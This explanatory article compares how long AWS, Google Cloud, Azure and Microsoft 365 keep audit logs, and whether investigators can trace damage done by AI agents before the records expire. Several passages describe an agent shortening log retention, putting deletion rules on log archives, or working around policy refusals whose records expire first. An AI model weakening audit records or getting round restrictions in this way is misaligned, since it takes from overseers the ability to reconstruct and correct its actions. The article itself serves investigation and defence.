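# How long cloud audit logs are kept, and whether damage by AI agents is found in time

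## Why does it matter how long an audit log is kept?

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft rent out computing over the internet. They keep an audit log for every customer, which records who did what to which resource, and when. For example, the provider adds an entry when someone deletes a server, opens a database to the public or gives a colleague new permissions. Customers use these entries to find out what happened when something has gone wrong and nobody remembers or admits causing it. Providers delete the entries after a set time, which is 90 days in AWS's free record and longer in some other services.

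How long a log is kept matters more once software starts making changes on its own. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions in other systems through tools, credentials and interfaces. A company might give an agent credentials to clean up its storage or cut its cloud bill, and the agent's mistakes go into the same log as everyone else's. Some mistakes are obvious within minutes, such as one that takes down a website. Others do no harm for weeks, and by the time anyone investigates, the provider may have deleted the log entry showing what happened.

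### What an entry contains

According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, the purpose of these logs is to answer "who did what, where, and when?" Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs* includes a sample entry from 27 May 2019, at 16:24:56 UTC. It shows that the account user@example.com changed the list of who may do what in a project, giving itself a new role that allows it to read private logs. The entry lists a web application in that project as the resource. An investigator could reconstruct exactly what this user did and still not know whether it was routine administration or the first step of a break-in.

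AWS's audit log service, CloudTrail, writes similar entries. The table below compares the main fields, as given in AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* and Google Cloud's *AuditLog*.

| Question | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the request? | userIdentity | authenticationInfo |
| What was the action? | eventName | methodName |
| On which resource? | resources | resourceName |
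| When? | eventTime | timestamp |
| With what parameters? | requestParameters | request |
| From what address and software? | sourceIPAddress, userAgent | callerIp, callerSuppliedUserAgent |
| What was the state before the change? | no dedicated field | resourceOriginalState |
| Why? | no dedicated field | reason, if the caller sends one |

Some of these fields can be incomplete. AWS omits a request's parameters when they exceed 100 KB, and Google Cloud may leave out parameters that are very large or privacy-sensitive. The caller supplies the name of the calling software, and Google Cloud warns that this name is not authenticated, so an agent's name in that field is only weak evidence of who acted.

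The bigger gap is that a log may not record why a request was made. Google Cloud's *System parameters* describes an optional header in which callers can give a reason, such as a support-case number, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* explains how to attach up to four custom notes to a request involving stored files. But an agent will send this information only if its developer built it to, and any reason it gives is its own account of why it acted. Google Cloud's log format also includes a field for requests from agents. As of 31 October 2026, that field had no defined contents, so it could show at most that some agent was involved.

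An agent's reason for making a change is usually recorded in the agent transcript, not the audit log. The transcript is the agent's own record of its instructions, reasoning and tool calls (requests to other systems). Whoever runs the agent stores the transcript separately from the provider's log, with its own retention period. An investigator would want both, because the transcript may explain the change, while the audit log is the provider's evidence that it happened and under which identity. Investigators tend to start with the audit entry, because its time and identity indicate which transcript to open.

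### Management events and data events

Providers do not record everything by default, and the dividing line is important for the rest of the subject. A management event is a record of a change to a resource or its settings, such as deleting a server or altering permissions. Google Cloud's name for this is Admin Activity. A data event is a record of an operation on the contents of a resource, such as reading or deleting one file, and Google Cloud's name for that is Data Access. (Google Cloud also counts the reading of settings as Data Access, so the two companies' categories do not match perfectly.)

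Management events are logged by default, and Google Cloud's customers cannot turn off Admin Activity logs. Data events are mostly not logged by default because there are so many of them. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* describes them as "often high-volume activities", and AWS charges extra to log them. Google Cloud disables Data Access logs by default for everything except BigQuery, its data-analysis service.

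Both companies store files in containers called buckets. If an agent deletes a whole bucket, the provider records it as a management event. If the agent instead deletes ten thousand files inside the bucket one by one, each deletion is a data event, which the provider doesn't record under the default settings. Keeping the log longer would not help find those deletions, because they were never in it.

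### How entries expire

The retention window is the number of days a provider keeps a record before deleting it. Each entry has its own expiry date, counted from the day of the action, so with a 90-day window, an entry from 1 March expires on 30 May. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes the free event history as an immutable record of the past 90 days of management events. Immutable means that neither an agent nor a careless administrator can edit an entry while it exists, but the entry is still deleted after 90 days.

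An expiring log always contains the last 90 days of entries, so people find out that older entries are missing only when they search for them.

A customer who wants a longer record can set up an export, which continuously copies audit records to storage the customer controls. The export is set up as a trail in AWS and as a sink in Google Cloud. The customer decides how long to keep the copies. An export only covers entries from the time it starts, so setting one up after an incident will not recover entries that have already expired.

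### Three intervals

Whether an entry is still there when somebody needs it depends on three stretches of time:

- from the action to the damage
- from the damage to the moment someone notices it
- from that moment to the retrieval of the log.

The discovery delay is the time from an action to the moment someone notices the damage it caused, so it covers the first two stretches together. The tracing delay is the time from noticing the damage to someone retrieving the log. The record survives only if

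discovery delay + tracing delay < retention window.

The retention window starts when an action is logged, even if the damage comes later. This is easy to overlook because, to the victim, the incident begins when something breaks. If a change lies dormant for two months, two months of the window have passed before there is anything to notice.

The three stretches also have different causes, so different people can shorten them. The time from action to damage depends on the kind of change. Deleting a server in use does harm at once, while a rule that takes effect later does not. Someone who reviews recent changes might catch such a rule before it does any harm, but they would have to look for trouble with no sign of it. How long damage goes unnoticed depends mostly on how often anyone uses the thing that was damaged. The tracing delay depends on the organization, because someone has to suspect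 a change in the cloud account rather than a fault in another program, and then find a colleague with permission to read the log. The search can also be slow. AWS limits a search of its event history to one account and one geographic region at a time, with a single filter besides the time range, so a company with many accounts may have to repeat the search dozens of times.

### An invented example: the invoice bucket

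The following case is invented, but the AWS features in it are real.

On 1 March, a company creates an AWS bucket for its invoices. The same day, an AI agent instructed to cut costs adds a rule that deletes each file in the bucket 60 days after its creation. AWS calls this a lifecycle rule. Such rules are an ordinary way to save money on files that nobody needs for long, but the company needs to keep its invoices for longer than 60 days.

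| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The agent adds the rule |
| 30 April | 60 | The first invoices reach their limit and vanish |
| 30 May | 90 | A 90-day record of the rule's creation expires |
| 30 June | 121 | Accountants notice that invoices are missing |
| 3 July | 124 | An engineer looks for the log entry |
| 28 August | 180 | A 180-day record would expire |
| 5 April, next year | 400 | A 400-day record would expire |

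The date of the first loss is approximate because AWS runs lifecycle rules once a day and rounds the expiry time to the next midnight UTC. The rule therefore deletes files from 1 March at the end of 30 April or a little later. It then deletes another day's invoices each day, and by 30 June nearly everything from March and April is gone.

The discovery delay here is 121 days, with 60 days before the damage began and another 61 before someone noticed it. The tracing delay is only three days, but the total of 124 days still exceeds a 90-day window by 34 days. A 180-day window would have left 56 days to spare, and a 400-day window would have left 276.

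AWS recorded the agent's action. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* includes setting a lifecycle rule among the bucket-level actions that CloudTrail logs by default. (S3 is AWS's file storage service.) The entry appears as PutBucketLifecycle, although the command that creates it is called PutBucketLifecycleConfiguration. Until 30 May, anyone with access to the account could have looked up which identity set the rule and when, even if no one had turned on anything in advance.

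Files deleted by a lifecycle rule leave no entries in CloudTrail, even if the customer pays for data events. AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations* explains that CloudTrail captures requests to S3's external endpoints, whereas lifecycle rules act through internal ones. The deletions can therefore continue after the entry for the rule has expired without adding anything to the log. Google Cloud likewise states that its audit logs do not track changes made by its equivalent feature.

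AWS has a second, optional log that covers these deletions, the server access log. If the company had enabled it for the bucket, the engineer would find a line marked S3.EXPIRE.OBJECT for each expired invoice. AWS delivers these lines on a best-effort basis and cautions against treating them as a complete account. They would also trace the deletions only to the rule, not to the identity that set it. AWS recorded that identity only in the entry of 1 March, which had been gone for five weeks.

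On 3 July the rule is still in force, so the engineer can see it in the bucket's settings and remove it to stop further losses. But the engineer can't tell from AWS's default record whether the rule came from the agent, a colleague, an old script or an intruder with stolen credentials, and each of those calls for a different response. The agent might also have put a 180-day rule on a bucket of contracts on 1 March, in which case the first contracts would be deleted around 28 August, eight weeks after the engineer's search. With the March log entry, the engineer could have looked for everything else the same identity did that day and found the second rule in time. Without it, the engineer would have to inspect every resource the agent might have touched, assuming anyone suspects the agent at all.

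Keeping the audit log longer would not have restored the invoices. For that, the company would have needed a backup or versioning, a setting that makes S3 keep earlier versions of files. In a bucket without versioning, expiry permanently deletes a file, according to AWS's *Expiring objects*. With versioning on, AWS only adds a marker that hides the current version, so the company could have restored its invoices unless another rule had also deleted the old versions.

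The outcome depends heavily on the dates. If the accountants had noticed on 1 May, the same three-day search would have ended on day 64, with 26 days left in a 90-day window. If the agent had chosen 90 days for its rule instead of 60, the log entry would have expired on the day the first invoices reached their limit, and even an accountant who checked the bucket every morning would have been too late.

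## How long do AWS, Google Cloud and Azure keep records of changes?

AWS keeps its free record of changes for 90 days, Microsoft's Azure keeps its record for 90 days, and Google Cloud keeps its record for 400. Customers cannot change these periods. The figures are not fully comparable, because Google Cloud's 400 days apply to only part of its audit log and AWS entries can be hard to find even before they expire.

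### AWS: 90 days, searched one region at a time

AWS turns on CloudTrail's event history when a customer opens an account, and customers can't change how long it keeps records or what it includes. A customer who exports records through a trail can exclude certain services that generate many events, but the event history still includes them.

AWS keeps recording the 90-day event history even if a customer stops or deletes a trail. If an agent deletes a company's trail while tidying up an account, AWS stops adding to the long-term copy, but the event history still has an entry for the deletion. That entry expires after 90 days. If nobody has noticed the deletion by then, the company starts to lose the records made since, one day's worth each day.

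AWS extended the window from 7 days to 90 on 12 December 2017 (AWS, 2017). Under the old limit, the entry for the lifecycle rule in the invoice example would have expired on 8 March, more than seven weeks before the first invoice disappeared. AWS sometimes adds new kinds of event to the record but does not add past events of those kinds, so each new kind has a full 90-day history only after 90 days.

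A search allows only one filter besides the time range, so an investigator can look up everything a particular user did or everything that happened to a particular server, but cannot combine the two. Each search also covers only one region. AWS records changes to a database server in the region where someone made them, but it records changes to permissions in the region where the permissions service has its single endpoint. An investigator who searches only the deleted server's region may therefore find the deletion but miss the permission change that made it possible.

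AWS directs customers who need a longer record to a trail or to CloudTrail Lake, a paid service for storing and searching events. AWS closed CloudTrail Lake to new customers from 31 May 2026.

### Google Cloud: 400 days for some entries, 30 for others

Google Cloud sorts audit entries into containers called log buckets, which are separate from the storage buckets that hold customers' files. An entry's retention window depends on which log bucket it is in. Google Cloud automatically creates two log buckets, named _Required and _Default, for each project, which is the unit in which customers group their resources. It does the same for each folder of projects and for the organization as a whole. By default, Google Cloud divides the entries between them like this:

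- **_Required** holds management events, which Google Cloud calls Admin Activity. It also holds System Event entries, which record changes by Google Cloud's own systems, such as adding servers when demand rises.
- **_Default** holds Data Access entries, if the customer has enabled them, and Policy Denied entries, which record that Google Cloud refused an account access because of a security policy.

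According to Google Cloud's *Logging quotas and usage limits*, log entries stay in the _Required bucket for 400 days and in the _Default bucket for 30 days. Customers cannot change the 400-day period or keep entries out of the _Required bucket, and they are not charged for this storage.

In a project, customers can set the _Default bucket to keep entries for anywhere from 1 day to 3,650 days (about ten years). In a folder or organization, the period is fixed at 30 days, and a customer who wants to keep entries longer has to route them to a log bucket in a project. Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging* lists a price of $0.50 per GiB (roughly a billion bytes) for storing log entries, in effect since July 2018, with the first 50 GiB per project free each month. That price includes the first 30 days of storage, and since January 2022 Google Cloud has charged $0.01 per GiB for each further month.

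An agent with the right permissions can shorten a retention period that customers are able to change. For example, if a company has raised the retention period of its _Default bucket to a year, an agent told to cut the logging bill could set it back to 30 days, or even to one day. It could not shorten the retention period of the _Required bucket.

Google Cloud's 400-day period applies to administrative changes, not to the whole audit log. Its product page advertises 400 days of free retention for "all the admin and data access events", but its documentation puts Data Access entries in the 30-day bucket, and *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* lists them as chargeable. The documentation is the better guide because it gives the period for each bucket, and the product page's own price notes limit the free 400 days to the _Required bucket.

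The difference in retention periods could mislead an investigator. Suppose an agent overwrites a table in BigQuery, where Google Cloud logs data access by default, and then changes who has access to the project. Google Cloud deletes the entry for the overwrite, a Data Access event, after 30 days but keeps the entry for the permissions change for 400 days. An investigator on day 100 would find only the permissions change and might conclude that the agent had done nothing else.

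Records of refused attempts also expire early. An agent might be blocked by a security policy several times before it finds another way to finish its task. Google Cloud would keep the records of those refusals for 30 days and the record of the agent's final change for 400 days, so the evidence that the agent had worked around a restriction would be deleted first.

Google Cloud's log is easier to search than AWS's. One request to its logging interface can cover up to 100 projects and combine several conditions, such as an account, an action and a resource. But reading Data Access entries in the _Default bucket requires a stronger permission than reading Admin Activity entries. An investigator should check that they have permission to see an entry before concluding that it has expired.

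### Azure: 90 days

Azure's equivalent is the Activity Log. Microsoft keeps its entries for 90 days and then deletes them, according to *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. The log is on by default and free at any volume, and customers cannot change or delete its entries. It mostly records when resources are created, updated or deleted, and usually leaves out read-only operations. Separate resource logs, which customers have to switch on, record requests to the contents of a resource, such as database queries.

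Azure keeps some records in its Activity Log for longer than Google Cloud keeps similar ones. Microsoft's *Azure Activity Log event schema* describes a category for actions by Azure Policy, a service that enforces a customer's rules on its resources, and this category includes refusals. Azure therefore keeps these refusals for 90 days, while Google Cloud keeps Policy Denied entries for 30 days, though the two kinds of refusal are not identical.

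The standard view of the log covers one subscription, which is a container for resources that a customer manages and pays for together. Investigators can filter it by resource, type of operation or the identity that started the operation, or by several of these at once. Some important events appear elsewhere. For example, Microsoft lists the creation of a new subscription in a separate log for the whole organization, so someone looking for everything an agent had set up would have to check both logs.

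For some events, the Azure portal also shows what changed on the resource in the 30 minutes before and after the operation. In Microsoft's example, an investigator can see the size of a virtual machine before and after someone changed it. AWS's entries have no dedicated field for a resource's earlier state.

The Activity Log is also the only place where Azure records who created a resource. Microsoft says this is one of the most common reasons for keeping the log longer. An agent might start an expensive server for a test and never shut it down. If the company questioned the bill four months later, Azure would no longer have a record of who created the server unless the company had exported the log.

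To keep entries for longer than 90 days, a customer needs a diagnostic setting, which is Azure's form of export.

### Exported copies have their own windows

Exporting logs does not always keep them for longer, because the exported copies have their own retention period. In AWS, a trail delivers log files to a storage bucket, where they stay indefinitely unless the customer deletes them or sets a rule that does. Google Cloud and Azure have default retention periods that can be shorter than customers expect.

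Many Azure customers send the Activity Log to Log Analytics, Microsoft's service for storing and searching logs. The default retention there is also 90 days, although customers can raise it to up to 12 years. If they export the log but keep the default, they can search the entries in more ways but do not keep them any longer.

In Google Cloud, a copy of a log entry can expire long before the original. According to Google Cloud's *Configure log buckets*, log buckets that customers create keep entries for 30 days by default. If a company's security team copies Admin Activity entries from every project into one central log bucket and leaves that default unchanged, the team won't find the entry for a change made 31 days earlier. The team may assume that the entry has expired everywhere, but the original will stay in the _Required bucket of the project where the change took place for another 369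 days.

Customers can also export Azure's log to ordinary file storage. The diagnostic setting that controls the export used to include a retention period for these files, but Microsoft disabled that feature on 30 September 2025, according to its *Migrate from diagnostic settings storage retention to Azure Storage lifecycle management*. Customers who want the files to expire now use a lifecycle rule on the storage.

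The same kind of rule deleted the invoices in the earlier example. An agent with access to the storage could apply one to the company's log archive, since the archive is made up of files in the company's own account. The rule would not delete the provider's original entries, so the short default record has some value even for a company that exports everything.

### The defaults compared

The table shows the default records as of December 2026.

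| | AWS event history | Google Cloud _Required | Google Cloud _Default | Azure Activity Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 90 days | 400 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Main contents | Management events | Admin Activity, System Event | Policy Denied, and Data Access where enabled | Changes to resources, policy actions, service alerts |
| Can the customer change the window? | No | No | Yes in projects (1 to 3,650 days), no in folders and organizations | No |
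| Price | Free | Free | $0.50 per GiB after the first 50 GiB a month, then $0.01 per GiB for each month past 30 days | Free |
| Scope of one search | One account, one region | Up to 100 projects | Up to 100 projects | One subscription in the standard view |
| Filters besides time | One | Several | Several | Several |
| How to keep entries longer | Trail | Sink | Longer setting or sink | Diagnostic setting |

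### An example: one deleted database server

An AI agent told to remove unused resources might delete a database server that holds a company's old orders. Hardly anyone uses the server, so it could be some time before an employee notices.

All three providers record this deletion by default. AWS records every action in RDS, its database service, in the event history. Google Cloud's *View instance logs* confirms that changes to servers in Cloud SQL, its database service, go into the Admin Activity log. In Azure, the deletion goes through Resource Manager, which handles changes to resources. Microsoft records the start of such an operation and whether it succeeded, along with the time, the resource and the caller. The caller may be listed as a person's email address or the name of a software account. An agent with its own account appears under that account, but an agent using an employee's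 login appears as the employee.

The next table is for a company that doesn't export its logs and searches them on the day someone discovers the loss, so the tracing delay is zero.

| Loss noticed after | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Entry available for 30 more days | Available for 340 more days | Available for 30 more days |
| 120 days | Expired 30 days ago | Available for 280 more days | Expired 30 days ago |
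| 200 days | Expired 110 days ago | Available for 200 more days | Expired 110 days ago |
| 450 days | Expired 360 days ago | Expired 50 days ago | Expired 360 days ago |

After 60 days, the entry for the deletion is still available in all three clouds, but an investigator in AWS or Azure may have less time than the table shows. If the agent started work three weeks before it deleted the server, the entries for its first changes would expire in nine days.

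After 120 days, only the Google Cloud customer can still look up who deleted the server. The AWS and Azure customers would have to rely on the agent's transcript, if someone kept it and thinks to check it.

At 200 days, the Google Cloud customer still has half the retention period left. However, any Data Access entries expired on day 30 under the default setting, and these might have shown whether the agent had looked at the server's settings before deciding that nobody needed it. The investigator can establish what the agent did and when, but has less evidence of why.

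When someone notices the loss on day 450, none of the three default records still contains the deletion. Google Cloud's entry lasted the longest, but it expired 50 days earlier, so a faster search would not have helped.

How often people use a resource largely determines which of these cases applies. If a company uses a database only on the first day of each quarter, the uses are 90 to 92 days apart. If an agent deletes the database just after one use, a 90-day record of the deletion will have expired, or be about to, by the time anyone misses the database. If the company uses the database only once a year, a 400-day record leaves about five weeks after the next use to find the entry.

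## How long do Microsoft 365 and other business services keep them?

Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of email, documents and chat, keeps most audit records for 180 days and some for a year. The period depends on the service where the action took place and the user's license, whereas Azure gives every customer the same 90 days. If two employees with different licenses edit the same document on the same morning, their records can expire six months apart. The same is true of two AI agents working under those employees' accounts.

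### Audit (Standard) and Audit (Premium)

Purview Audit, part of Microsoft's Purview set of data security and compliance tools, keeps the audit log for Microsoft 365. It gathers records from dozens of Microsoft services into a single log, which investigators can search by activity, user and date. It is on by default for most organizations.

Microsoft's audit service has two versions. According to the company's licensing guidance, Audit (Standard) comes with plans such as Microsoft 365 E3, and Audit (Premium) comes with the higher-tier E5 plan or certain add-ons.

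Audit (Standard) keeps all records for 180 days. Microsoft kept records made before 17 October 2023 for only 90 days. The last of those expired in January 2024, but the 90-day figure still appears in older guides.

Audit (Premium) keeps records from four services for one year:

- Exchange, which handles email
- SharePoint, which stores a company's shared files
- OneDrive, which stores each employee's own files
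- Entra, which manages accounts and sign-ins.

Records from all other services still expire after 180 days. If an agent deletes a SharePoint folder and a Teams channel on the same day, Premium keeps the record of the folder's deletion about twice as long as the channel's.

Each Purview audit record has a field called Workload, which identifies the service. The one-year policy covers records whose Workload value is Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive or AzureActiveDirectory (Entra's former name). Many of the records specific to agents have a different value, so this policy does not cover them.

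The table shows the resulting periods.

| Who acted | Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| A user with Standard, or a guest | 180 days | 180 days |
| A user with Premium | 1 year | 180 days |
| A user with Premium, under a custom policy | 7 days to 1 year | 7 days to 1 year |
| A user with Premium and the ten-year add-on, under a custom policy | 7 days to 10 years | 7 days to 10 years |

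### The window follows the user's license

The retention period depends on the license of the user who performed the action, regardless of the investigator's license or who owns the file. According to Microsoft's page on retention policies as of 26 April 2026, the one-year period applies only to activity by users with an E5 license or an equivalent add-on. Purview keeps records of activity by everyone else, including guests from outside the company, for 180 days.

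Many companies buy E5 for some employees and E3 for the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government agency responsible for cybersecurity, warns in *Audit* that Purview keeps each user's records only for as long as that user's license permits, even if the company's policy sets a longer period.

In such a company, the log becomes incomplete after 180 days. An investigator searching for changes made to a SharePoint folder 250 days earlier would find those made by E5 users but not those made by E3 users. Because the search would still return results, the investigator might not realize that any records had expired.

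Even with the license, an administrator must enable a component called Advanced Auditing for each user who will have the Premium features, according to Microsoft's setup instructions. Microsoft also acknowledges in its licensing guidance that some services may not yet check whether a user has the right license. Some companies may therefore find records kept longer than the period they paid for, but they can't count on this because Microsoft says it could start enforcing the requirement.

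### Custom policies can lengthen or shorten the window

Premium customers can create up to 50 retention policies that override the default periods. A policy can apply to everything or only to particular services, activities or users. The administrator chooses its period from a fixed list that runs from 7 days to 10 years. If two policies cover the same record, the one with the higher priority applies.

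Keeping records for more than a year requires a ten-year add-on license on top of E5, even for the three-, five- and seven-year options. The user who performs the action must have the license.

A custom policy overrides the default even when its retention period is shorter. If an administrator sets a 30-day policy for email activity, Purview deletes those records after 30 days instead of a year. An agent with the Organization Configuration role, which allows an account to create these policies, could do the same. If told to reduce the data the company stores, it might cut the period for SharePoint records to seven days. The new policy would appear on Purview's policy page, but someone would have to look there to notice it.

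### Buying Premium after an incident does not help

Purview sets a record's retention period when it logs the record, based on the license and policies in force at the time. Later changes "affect only new data, not already logged data", according to Microsoft's training module *Configure audit retention with Audit (Premium)*.

Suppose an agent working under an E3 user's account deletes a set of SharePoint files on 1 March. The company notices on 1 June, buys the user an E5 license that afternoon and creates a ten-year policy. The record of the deletion still expires on 28 August, because the purchase affects only later activity in that account. The company has 88 days left to find the record and save a copy, which doesn't require the new license.

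This rule also limits the harm an agent can do by shortening the policy. If the agent cuts the retention period to seven days, new records expire after a week, but those already in the log, including records of the agent's earlier actions, keep their original expiry dates.

Investigators should not leave the search until the last day of the retention period. ASD says an action can take up to 24 hours to appear in the log, and the search itself can be slow. Tobias Asböck, a systems engineer, reports in Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* that a search covering 90 days took seven minutes on one day and three hours and 20 minutes on another.

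### Records of Copilot and of changes to agents: 180 days

An agent leaves some of the same records a person would, such as a SharePoint entry for an edited file. Other records exist only because an AI system was involved. For example, when an employee asks Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarize a document, Purview records who asked, when, and which files Copilot used.

These AI-specific records last 180 days by default, even if the employee has an E5 license. According to Microsoft, their Workload field can be Copilot, ConnectedAIApp or AIApp, and none of these is on the one-year list. A Microsoft training page also lists 180 days as the default for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft gives the same period for Security Copilot, its assistant for security teams.

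Purview also records what administrators do to agents, such as deploying, blocking or removing them. According to a Microsoft notice (2025), this logging began in late October 2025. Sources differ on how long the records last. *Control 3.1*, part of a community guide for financial firms, lists 180 days even under Premium, while Topedia lists up to 365 days for customers with E5.

The 180-day figure fits Microsoft's rule better. Asböck searches for these records under the workload M365AdminCenter, which is not on the one-year list either. An E5 customer can keep them for 365 days by creating a custom policy, which may be what Topedia means by "up to". A company without such a policy should expect to lose the records after 180 days.

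As a result, a Premium customer can lose the explanation for a change before the record of the change. Suppose an employee with an E5 license tells a Copilot agent to reorganize a SharePoint folder. Purview keeps the SharePoint records of the changed files for a year, but the record of the employee's exchange with the agent for only 180 days. For the next six months, an investigator can see that the files changed but may find nothing in Purview showing that the employee had asked an agent to do it.

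### Agents with their own accounts: 180 days or a year

Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), about its service for managing agents, describes two ways for an agent to get access. With delegated access, the agent acts on behalf of a person and uses that person's permissions. With its own access, the agent has its own account and permissions.

Delegated access is the simpler case. If Purview attributes the action to the person, that person's license determines how long the record lasts.

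Microsoft's rule is harder to apply to an agent with its own account, because it depends on a user's license and the FAQ says that agents do not need licenses. There are at least three ways to read it:

- **The agent counts as an unlicensed user.** Purview would then keep its records for 180 days, as it does for a guest.
- **The license of the person responsible for the agent counts.** Agent 365 requires a license for an agent's owner, sponsor or manager. Under the current rules for large companies, that person must already have a plan that includes Audit (Premium), so the agent's SharePoint records would last a year.
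- **The agent falls under a separate rule for software accounts.** Its records would then last a year regardless of anyone's license.

*Control 1.7*, another part of the community guide, describes a separate rule for non-user identities, which are accounts that belong to software rather than a person. A common type in Microsoft's systems is the service principal, which an application uses to sign in. According to the guide, Purview keeps records made by these accounts, including agents' service principals, for exactly one year, and customers cannot change this period, even with a custom policy or the ten-year add-on.

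The guide attributes this rule to Microsoft's overview of Purview Audit, but the overview did not contain it on 12 May 2026, nor did Microsoft's page on retention policies on 26 April. *Control 3.1* repeats the claim, but it is on the same website, so it is not independent confirmation. Both parts of the guide give May 2026 as the date of their last check. Microsoft may have added the rule later that month, or the guide may be wrong.

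Microsoft's pages about agents don't say how long audit records of agent activity are kept. As of June 2026, Microsoft's page on Purview and Agent 365 told customers to "audit an agent instance as you would a user" and said that auditing is on automatically for each new agent. This suggests that the ordinary rules for users apply. The FAQ, dated 13 August 2026, lists audit logs for agent activity twice, once among the features that every customer gets and once among those that require an Agent 365 license.

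Microsoft and the community guide could also both be right, but about different agents. An agent created through Agent 365 can have an account that works much like an employee's, while an agent a company builds itself may sign in as a service principal. Purview might treat the first as a user and the second as software.

Until Microsoft publishes a clear rule, it is safest to assume that the records of an agent with its own account last 180 days and that a custom policy will not extend them. A company can test this by searching for something it knows the agent did more than 180 days ago. If the record is there, Purview keeps the agent's records for longer than 180 days. If it isn't, Purview may never have logged that action, so it is worth checking whether Purview has logged recent actions of the same kind.

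### An example: one agent, three accounts

In this invented case, a company uses an AI agent to tidy up its project files in SharePoint. The agent first uses the account of an assistant with an E3 license. A month later the company moves it to the account of a manager with an E5 license, and a month after that gives it its own account. The company has no custom policies.

The agent damages some files under each account. On 2 November, an employee opens an old project and finds whole sections missing from several documents.

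| Date of edits | Account | Record expires | On 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Assistant (E3) | 28 August | Expired 66 days ago |
| 1 April | Manager (E5) | 1 April, next year | Available for 150 more days |
| 1 May | The agent's own, if 180 days apply | 28 October | Expired 5 days ago |
| 1 May | The agent's own, if one year applies | 1 May, next year | Available for 180 more days |

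If the agent's own records last 180 days, the investigator finds records of only the April edits. The records from March and May have expired, even though May is more recent than April. The agent was using the manager's account in April, so the surviving records may point to the manager. The investigator could easily conclude that the manager damaged a few files that month and that nothing else happened.

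The manager might remember starting the agent through Copilot. Purview would have recorded that exchange on 1 April, but under the 180-day default the record would have expired on 28 September, 35 days before anyone noticed the damage.

If the agent's own records are kept for a year, the investigator would also find the edits from May, this time under the agent's name. That would probably lead the investigator to ask what else the agent had done and whether it had used other accounts before. The records from March would still be missing, but the investigator would know to check the files themselves for damage from that month.

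The company could have avoided most of this uncertainty by giving the assistant an E5 license before the agent began work. The records from March would then have lasted until the following March. Upgrading the assistant in April would not have extended how long those records were kept.

### Other business services

Several Microsoft services keep logs outside Purview, each for its own length of time. Entra is the most important for agents because it records how an account signed in. *Interpreting Audit Sign-In Records for Service Principals*, a February 2025 article from Office 365 for IT Pros, says that Entra keeps sign-in records for service principals for 30 days. The article recommends checking them for unexpected service principals, access from outside the company, and applications that sign in with a stored secret instead of a safer method.

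An investigator examining an agent's work two months later may therefore still find records of what it changed, but no longer find its sign-ins in Entra's own log. If someone had stolen the agent's credentials, those sign-in records might have been the best way to tell the thief's actions from the agent's.

Intune, which companies use to manage laptops and phones, once kept audit records for longer than Microsoft had promised in its documentation. In *Intune audit logs will only be retained for one year* (2024), Microsoft announced that from April 2024 it would keep them for only a year, and told customers to export anything older before then. A customer who relied on the longer history and missed the notice would have lost the records older than a year.

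Dataverse, the database behind many of the business applications that companies build with Microsoft's tools, lets administrators keep its audit log for a set number of days or forever, according to *Control 1.7*. *Control 1.7* also reports that from May 2026 Dataverse would stop sending Purview the values of a field before and after a change. Customers who want to know what an agent overwrote then have to look in Dataverse itself, so the retention period they choose there matters more.

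The table gives the default period for each type of record, with the date of the information.

| Record | Default window | Can the customer change it? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra activity in Purview | 1 year for E5 users, 180 days for others | Yes, with Premium | April 2026 |
| Copilot interactions in Purview | 180 days | Yes, with Premium | May 2026 |
| Changes to agents by administrators, in Purview | 180 days | Yes, with Premium | May 2026 |
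| Security Copilot activity in Purview | 180 days | Yes, with a retention policy | June 2026 |
| Use of non-Microsoft AI apps, in Purview | None unless the customer turns on paid logging, then 180 days | Not stated | May 2026 |
| Service principal sign-ins in Entra's own log | 30 days | Not stated | February 2025 |
| Intune audit log | 1 year | Not stated | March 2024 |
| Dataverse's own audit log | Set by the customer | Yes, up to forever | May 2026 |

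Google Workspace, Salesforce, Slack and the sign-in service Okta have their own audit logs, and Purview's retention periods do not apply to them. If an agent reads a request in Slack, updates a customer's details in Salesforce and saves a contract in SharePoint, its work is spread over three logs, and an investigator can reconstruct the whole task only until the first of those records expires. Before an agent starts this kind of work, the company should check each provider's documentation for how long logs are kept on its plan.

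## Which records of an agent's work are missing or expire sooner?

When an investigator searches a log and finds nothing, the entry may have expired, or the provider may never have recorded one. Most agents also leave a transcript that may explain why they acted, but it often lasts only 30 days.

### File deletions in AWS

According to AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?*, data events never appear in AWS's event history. These include deleting a file from a bucket and changing an item in DynamoDB, one of AWS's database services. If an agent deleted 40,000 files from a bucket one at a time and then deleted the empty bucket, the event history would show only the bucket's deletion, even if data event logging was turned on.

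To record data events, a customer has to add the relevant resources to a trail beforehand. The entries go into the trail's log files, so an investigator who searches only the event history could wrongly conclude that AWS recorded nothing.

As with Purview, searching for a recent action of the same kind can show whether AWS is recording such actions now. But the settings may have been different when the damage happened. AWS treats setting up logging as a management event, so the event history can help show whether anyone changed the settings in the past 90 days.

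### File deletions and agent requests in Google Cloud

Because Google Cloud leaves most Data Access logs off, its storage service does not record file deletions by default, although it does record changes to an existing file's access list. It also records the deletion of a "managed folder", which can have its own permissions, but not the deletion of an ordinary folder.

Even in BigQuery, where Data Access logs are on by default, Google Cloud removes callers' identities from the entries unless certain conditions are met, so an entry may show that a table changed but not who changed it. The audit log also doesn't track access to files that are open to the public, even if customers enable Data Access logs.

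Agents can also call Google Cloud's services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Google Cloud runs more than 50 MCP servers, and when it announced them, it presented its audit logs as a way to "perform forensic audits of agentic actions". Those audits would be incomplete by default, because Google Cloud leaves Data Access logs for its MCP servers off unless the customer enables the DATA_READ setting for the service mcp.googleapis.com. Requests that need permission to make administrative changes go into the Admin Activity log without any setup.

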